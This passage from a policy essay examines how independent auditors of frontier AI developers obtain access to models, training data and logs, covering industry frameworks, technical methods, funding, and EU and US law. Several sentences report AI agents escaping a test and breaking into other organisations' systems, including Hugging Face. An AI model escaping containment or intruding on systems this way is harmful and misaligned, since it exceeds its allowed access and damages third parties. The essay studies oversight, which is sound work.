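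Shared terms save each side from negotiating from scratch, and they let readers compare audits. They also give a small evaluator some backing when it asks for more than a developer first offers. But AEF-1 doesn't oblige any developer to agree, and it doesn't give an auditor permission to read a publisher's archive or a bank's logs.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard also leaves gaps on independence. Its employment question asks whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who is discussing a job there, can answer no. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but the checklist did not flag them. By comparison, the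 journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling that evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

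The Forum could fix both gaps with a few more lines. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because as long as the developer chooses its evaluators, no checklist can stop them from hoping to be invited back.

Developers have begun to write their own common practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its report on third-party assessments describes how member firms use these assessments, "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. Each developer can still decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

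### One exercise across several developers

An evaluator can also examine several companies at once under a single plan. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes one such assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

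After the companies read their private reports and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote one public report about all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but no company had the right to approve the public report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right.

The design's one advantage over a chain of permissions is that no single company could stop the whole exercise. If Meta had refused, METR could still have assessed the other three companies. Each company could still block its own part entirely.

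The main weakness of METR's exercise was that any company could leave without public notice, for any reason, until it approved the disclosure of its information. Suppose five companies join and one withdraws after getting a worrying private report. Readers would see four reassuring reports and not know there had been a fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have concealed it. Announcing the participants at the start would solve the problem, but fewer might join.

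METR says it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relations with the companies. It also challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Answers without the underlying records

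In some arrangements, the auditor receives only answers to its questions, not the records themselves. Anthropic tried this with real conversations in a pilot that began in February 2026 with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. All three already had a relationship with the company.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a process in which researchers wrote questions about conversations, such as what task the user was working on or whether Claude ever pushed back. They first tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Claude then read about 250,000 conversations for each group and answered the questions for each conversation. Anthropic Insights, a tool, clustered similar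 answers and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff checked the results by hand before sending them to the researchers, who had about 60 days to write up what they found. Anthropic paid for the runs.

Anthropic could review the write-ups for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it otherwise had no say in the conclusions. Before handing over the results, it removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. These were mainly groups that described how users got around its safeguards, which an auditor of those safeguards would have wanted to see.

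Anthropic tested the privacy protection by giving specialists at Imperial College London the results and two weeks to identify somebody, and they failed. The closest they came was linking one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to make this harder by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a group.

A higher minimum group size would make the tool less useful for finding rare faults. If Claude did something harmful in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about seven or eight cases. The tool might drop them all, because the privacy rule excludes small groups whether they reflect a rare kind of user or a rare failure of the model.

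Errors are also hard to find because nobody is allowed to open a conversation to check. Anthropic reports that some questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's real traffic. If a question asks for a problem in each conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. If Claude tends to overlook some fault in its own behaviour, its answers may overlook it too. METR partly addressed this by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study. An auditor would need a similar check for every new kind of question.

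The pilot avoided vetoes from business customers by using no data from Team, Enterprise or API accounts. Another version could include these customers if each ran it on its own logs and returned only the totals, but each customer would have to agree to run it.

### Sealed computers and mathematical proofs

Two technical methods could reduce how much the parties have to trust one another. One is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that works on data even the machine's owner can't read. It also produces a signed statement of which program it is running.

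Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a repeated newspaper article came from a publisher's licensed archive. The auditor writes a search program, and the developer and the publisher inspect it. Each encrypts its data and releases the key only to an enclave that proves it is running that program. The program returns a count of matches and the enclave erases its memory, without anyone having read anyone else's files.

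An enclave lets a licensor permit an auditor to run one search and nothing else, which addresses a common reason for refusing access. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 position paper from OpenMined, argues that owners withhold data because they lose control of every future use once they hand over a copy. The paper is about training, but a licensor faces the same problem with an auditor.

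An auditor who asks enough narrow questions can still learn private information from the program's answers. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each answer, so that no one person's data changes it much. Noise of about ten either way would hardly change a count of 600 but would obscure a count of seven, so rare events are again the hardest to study.

An enclave also can't verify that the developer loaded the real archive rather than a cleaned-up copy. A digital fingerprint of the data, recorded at training time, would help. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, particularly when they had physical access to the machine, which a developer or cloud host would have. The auditor must also decide on its questions in advance, as METR did for the Hugging Face investigation.

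The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. The auditor sends a prompt, and the developer returns an answer and a proof that weights with that fingerprint produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

A proof would catch a developer that swapped its model's real answers for better-looking ones, which Goyal and colleagues' artificial auditors couldn't do from the final answers alone. It could therefore replace inspection of the model's internals for checking whether the answers are real. It wouldn't show whether an answer was safe, why the model gave it, or, unless the developer also proved some of the answers customers receive, whether customers get the same model.

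The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is computing time. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had computed one output correctly. At that rate, proving 3,000 answers would take about a month on one machine, and frontier models are far larger.

The arrangements differ most in whose veto they affect:

| Arrangement | Veto it removes | Vetoes it leaves |
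|---|---|---|
| Advance-consent clause | That of any licensor, host or customer that signs | The developer's; those of parties that strike the clause out; privacy rights |
| AEF-1 | None | Everyone's |
| One exercise across several developers | Any one company's power to stop the whole exercise | Each developer's, over its own models and records |
| Anthropic Insights | In practice, most individual users' | Anthropic's; business customers' |
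| Secure enclave | None, but it weakens the fear of copying as a reason to refuse | That of everyone who holds a key |
| Proof of a model's outputs | None, but the auditor no longer needs the weights to check that answers are genuine | The developer's, over whether to take part |

### Who pays the auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for money has another reason to please it. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic said that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists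 yet.

On the same day as the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture doesn't meet that condition because it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Financial dependence is a weaker objection here than it would be for a small nonprofit. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would equal about 1.4% of one year's revenue. The business relationship is more worrying, because Accenture helps clients use AI, and a harsh report on Claude could embarrass a supplier and make Accenture's own product harder to sell.

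METR and Transluce avoid the problem by taking no payment for their embedded work, although they accept free computing or use of models. They rely on donors instead, and METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Few other evaluators could count on such funding, and donors can also have interests in AI companies.

With a shared fund, developers would pay for audits but not choose the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long. If the deepest audits each cost several million dollars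 a year, one company's contribution could pay for several.

Their model is TÜV, the German inspection system. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The boiler owners had a strong reason to pay, since a fault could destroy their own factories. AI developers would pay for audits that partly protect other people, so their contributions are more likely to shrink when money gets tight.

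*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends funding from a wider mix of companies, governments and outside donors, with no single indispensable funder and no company representatives on an auditor's board. A wider mix reduces the income lost if a funder leaves. A fund with four equal corporate contributors loses a quarter of its income when one quits in anger over a report, but only an eighth if governments and donors supply half the money.

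Neither proposal would give the auditor access unless contributors also promised to admit whichever assessor the fund selected, on terms such as those in AEF-1. The developer would then lose its choice of auditor, though it could still leave the fund.

### Competition law, capture and leaks

Competition authorities watch pools closely because rivals can use them to collude. A pool helps users when it combines permissions they need together, but harms them when it combines permissions that could replace each other, because the sellers no longer compete on price. MPEG LA's pool therefore had an expert check that each patent was necessary. ASCAP has operated under an American antitrust decree since 1941, and a federal court can set its fees if a user objects.

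Developers that agreed on common terms for auditors could run into the same problem. If four companies jointly decided that no auditor may search training data, none would gain a reputation for openness by allowing it. Common terms are safer as a minimum that any developer can exceed. A shared auditor could also reveal one developer's plans to a rival, even by accident. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with the antitrust concerns about a shared fund. METR wrote its private reports separately and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. This also deprived the public of comparisons it might have found useful.

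A pool may be more prone to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. If one body accredits auditors, sets their terms and pays them, developers need to influence only that body. METR's account of its four-company exercise shows that dependence on goodwill can affect an auditor's choices even when no company has the power to approve the report. Several evaluators with different funders would be harder to capture, but they would bring back some of the separate negotiations the pool was meant to eliminate.

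A shared auditor is also an attractive target for thieves. Suppose four developers each use a different auditor, and each auditor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is about 8%, but a breach normally exposes one developer. If all four use the same auditor, the chance is only 2%, but a breach exposes all of them. The expected number of exposed developers is the same, but sharing an auditor makes it more likely that all four are exposed at once. The two security incidents at METR in 2026 make this a realistic concern.

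A shared auditor could spend more on security than four small ones. It could leave each company's evidence on that company's premises and take away only its conclusions, so a break-in at the auditor's office would expose little of value. The auditor would then depend on each developer to preserve the evidence. The newspapers depended on OpenAI in the same way, and its engineers erased the file structure of the newspapers' searches.

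## When can the law override a refusal?

A law can force a developer to open its systems, which no shared arrangement can do. The European Union has had such a law in force since August 2026, but that law gives access to the European Commission and the experts it appoints, not to auditors acting on their own. It also binds only the developer, so a publisher's licence or a bank's contract may still block access. Compelling the developer is enough when only the developer is refusing, but in an anticommons the law also has to settle what happens to everyone else's rights.

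### Consent and liability rules

In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, nobody can take what someone owns unless the owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the owner's agreement by paying an amount that a court or another public body sets. For example, a family that wants to buy a house needs the owner's agreement, but a government that needs the land for a road can usually force a sale at market value.

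Calabresi and Melamed imagined a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels, next to a town of 100,000 that wants a park there. Each townsperson would pay $100, so the park is worth $10 million to the town. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, so the parcels are worth $8 million in total to the owners. A sale would create $2 million of value, but it fails if the owners hold out for more than $10,000 each. A compulsory purchase at $8,000 a parcel would let the town build the park.

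Compulsion is the usual remedy for holdouts because it removes their power to delay, but officials may set the wrong price. If the owners really valued their parcels at $12,000, a forced sale at $8,000 would still go through and destroy $2 million of value.

The same reasoning applies to an audit that needs the archives of 20 publishers. Suppose the audit is worth $1 million more than it costs, and a possible leak gives each publisher an expected loss of $5,000. The total expected loss is $100,000, so the audit should go ahead. But if each publisher could refuse and asked for $60,000, the total would be $1.2 million and the auditor would give up. A liability rule could give the auditor access in exchange for $5,000 per publisher, or for an insured promise to pay for any leak that happens, in which case nobody has to estimate the chance of one.

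American pesticide law already applies a liability rule to business data. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to give the government the results of expensive safety tests. After a period of exclusive use, a rival can rely on those results in its own application if it offers to pay, and arbitrators set the amount if the two companies can't agree.

Laws on access to AI mostly set conditions for overriding a refusal rather than a price. The authority has to give reasons, keep any secrets confidential and set a deadline, and the developer then has to comply.

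### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge its compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Each request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing.

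The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) followed in July with detailed rules. Access can include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must remove technical or other constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, which should keep it from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them.

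On paper, this access is at least as deep as the employee-like access that Anthropic promised METR, and the developer doesn't choose who gets it. But the regulation's examples cover the model and the machines it runs on, not training data or deployment logs. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that it may inspect those too. If that argument failed, it would have to request them under Article 91, and the developer would search its own records and send the results.

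The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with *any* developer in at least the previous 12 months. These links count against an expert but don't automatically disqualify one. METR and Apollo have agreements with leading developers, so this test may count most heavily against the most experienced evaluators. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

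These experts work for the European Commission and must keep sensitive information confidential. METR publishes its own reports, but nothing in the regulation gives these experts a right to do so. The Commission treats them separately from the external evaluators that developers can engage themselves to show compliance under its code of practice.

### How far enforcement had got by December 2026

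The Commission gained these powers on August 2, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, so the unit has roughly one person per company.

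In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the topics included external evaluation. A further round of questions in November covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

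Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not yet used its stronger power to access their models. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that urges the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

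The Act also may not cover the models involved, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt this. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. If courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission would have no access to internal-only models like those Transluce can examine at OpenAI but can't write about.

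### What happens to the developer's other duties

Articles 91 and 92 bind only the model's provider. Neither article releases the provider from its duties to publishers, cloud hosts or customers, so any release has to come from other law.

Contracts are probably the smallest problem. Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, and a European court is unlikely to award damages against a company for obeying European law. An American court applying a licence governed by New York law might be less willing to excuse a disclosure made to comply with an EU demand.

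Under European privacy law, a legal duty is enough to justify sharing personal data. A processor may also depart from its customer's instructions when EU or national law requires it to, though it usually has to tell the customer first. A bank that could stop Anthropic from showing the bank's conversations to an invited auditor would therefore have a much weaker case for keeping them from the European Commission.

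American privacy law could prohibit disclosures that EU regulators demand. The Stored Communications Act has no general exception for foreign regulators' demands. If the Act covers chatbot conversations, an American developer could face an EU fine for withholding them and a US lawsuit for handing them over.

A developer also can't supply data it doesn't have. AWS keeps Bedrock customers' conversations with Claude Fable, and Articles 91 and 92 don't let the Commission send AWS a demand as the host of someone else's model. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach.

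Once formal proceedings open, outside parties get some protection for secrets in the Commission's file. The Commission has to tell those who originated a document that the accused company's outside lawyers and experts may see it. If the Commission rejects their confidentiality claim, they have a week to object, after which it can order disclosure but must give reasons. A publisher whose licence is in the file could therefore contest who else sees it, but couldn't stop the Commission from obtaining it.

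### Researchers and auditors under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to what an outside auditor needs. It gives researchers access to non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and orders the platform to provide the data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show how they will protect the data, and publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them.

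The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides. A trade secret can therefore justify a different form of access, such as a secure computer that the researcher can't copy from, but it doesn't give the platform a simple right to refuse.

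The largest platforms came under the Act in August 2023, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data through this procedure until October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 37 of the same Act requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and to the platforms' premises. A firm cannot be the auditor if it sold the platform certain other services in the previous 12 months. The platform still chooses its auditor, whereas under Article 40 it does not choose the researcher or the research question.

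Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. A similar rule for AI developers could let METR apply to the AI Office for access to a model and its logs. The developer could dispute the conditions, but METR wouldn't have to stay on good terms with the developer to get access again.

### California and New York

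California's SB 53 requires companies that train very large models to publish information, but it gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They can redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

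A developer can comply without showing an auditor any weights, training data or logs. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in yearly sales would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion under the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 also has a narrow rule on reporting incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that it covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so their break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger the duty to report.

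California's choices in applying the law will affect other states and countries, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York has already followed California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to SB 53. The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger. An office within New York's financial regulator will oversee developers, but the Act gives private auditors no right of access.

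Neither state needed to release developers from their duties to publishers or customers, because neither sends anyone to inspect an archive or a log. A law that required audits would have to address whether those duties still apply. Huxiu's discussion of state laws mentions annual third-party audits and an Illinois measure that covers both the development and release of models. A developer could hire an auditor to comply with an audit requirement but still withhold some records, citing a customer's contract.

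### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. The original version from July would have required independent audits and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
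- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors first published an outline on November 19, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

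The approval requirement would affect other parties' vetoes even if the final law never mentioned them. A developer that couldn't release a model until the government had examined it would lose money every day that a publisher or cloud host delayed the examination, so it would have a strong reason, and the money, to buy their consent in advance. The requirement would do little for models that a company uses only internally, since the company never seeks approval to release them. Evaluators who work inside the company would be better placed to examine those models.

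Resident evaluators would overcome the developer's refusal, but their presence alone wouldn't cancel a bank's confidentiality clause or change the Stored Communications Act. Congress could address both in the same law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies share technical evidence of cyberattacks despite other laws and protected them from lawsuits for doing so, but required them to remove personal details unrelated to the threat. A similar clause for AI audits would release a developer from duties to others that conflict with the regulator's demands.

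The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. A duty to hire an auditor is weaker than a duty to show the auditor everything relevant, so the requirement's value will depend on the access terms.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can already do

Existing law already gives American regulators some powers to demand documents and testimony. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

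The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony from anyone it believes has relevant material, so in principle it could send a demand to a cloud host as well as a developer. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. The law restricts what the agency can publish, so outside auditors may learn nothing from an investigation.

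A settlement with the FTC could override a developer's refusal. These settlements often require a company to hire an outside assessor and give the assessor all relevant material that isn't legally privileged. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook required privacy assessments every two years for 20 years, by an assessor the FTC had to approve. A similar order against an AI developer would give an independent auditor a right of access, but only at that company and only after an investigation.

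| Law or power | Who gets access | To what | Duties to licensors, hosts and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Information, weights, source code, hosting systems | No release in the articles; EU privacy law makes room for the demand, but American law may not |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | Non-public platform data | Confidentiality can change the form of access |
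| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody; developers send or publish documents | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Hardly affected |
| Federal proposals | A new regulator, with resident evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Advanced models | Depends on the wording Congress adopts |
| FTC demands | The FTC | Documents, answers, testimony | The FTC can also send demands to hosts |

### Trade secrets and compensation

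The American Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide tests, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses company data it had promised to keep secret. It owes nothing if the company submitted the data knowing it could be disclosed. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients to the state, because the state could then publish them.

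These cases suggest that a law is safer if it allows confidential inspection without requiring publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division, with a redacted report for the public and the full version for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

An independent auditor's right to enter a developer's offices might be harder to defend than a government inspector's. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farm owners' property without compensation by letting union organisers onto their land. The Court distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections, which the government can often make a condition of a licence. Congress could reduce the risk of a similar ruling by making audits a condition of releasing a model, or by having auditors connect remotely.

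### Private conversations in government hands

Deployment logs raise a different objection, because users have the most to lose. A government agency that collected their conversations to check a model's safety might later want to use those conversations against them.

American courts limit such demands, but less firmly than users may want. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on the spot, because the hotels had no chance to challenge the demand first. The developer would have to bring any similar challenge, and its interests may differ from its users'. In 2018 the Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records held by phone companies. It hasn't decided whether chatbot conversations deserve the same protection, and the judge who upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs stressed that users had given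 their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

A law could forbid the use of audit records for policing or immigration, require masking, and let evaluators take away only statistics. It could also prevent the government from receiving the logs. Under Article 40, for example, a regulator approves the research, but the platform gives the data to the researcher. When the logs contain conversations, keeping them from the government is a good reason to prefer an independent auditor with a legal right of access over a government evaluator.

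### Theft, and evidence in lawsuits

Giving more people access to weights creates more chances to steal them, and governments have had sensitive data stolen before. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Evaluators who work on the developer's computers don't need a copy of the weights. However, the EU's rule on logging lets the Commission make a developer switch off its logs to keep the tests secret, though only as far as the evaluation requires. The developer then loses a way to notice that someone is copying the model. Developers could reasonably ask for an independent party to keep the logs instead.

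Compulsion also makes developers more afraid of lawsuits, because they can no longer keep damaging evidence out of an auditor's notes by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith auditors who follow best practices, but these would protect the auditor more than the developer. Another model is the American law that bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits. Airlines therefore have less reason to fear the board's findings, and passengers can still prove the same facts with other evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, publishers could search training data through the courts, as the newspapers did, but couldn't use a safety auditor's report as evidence.
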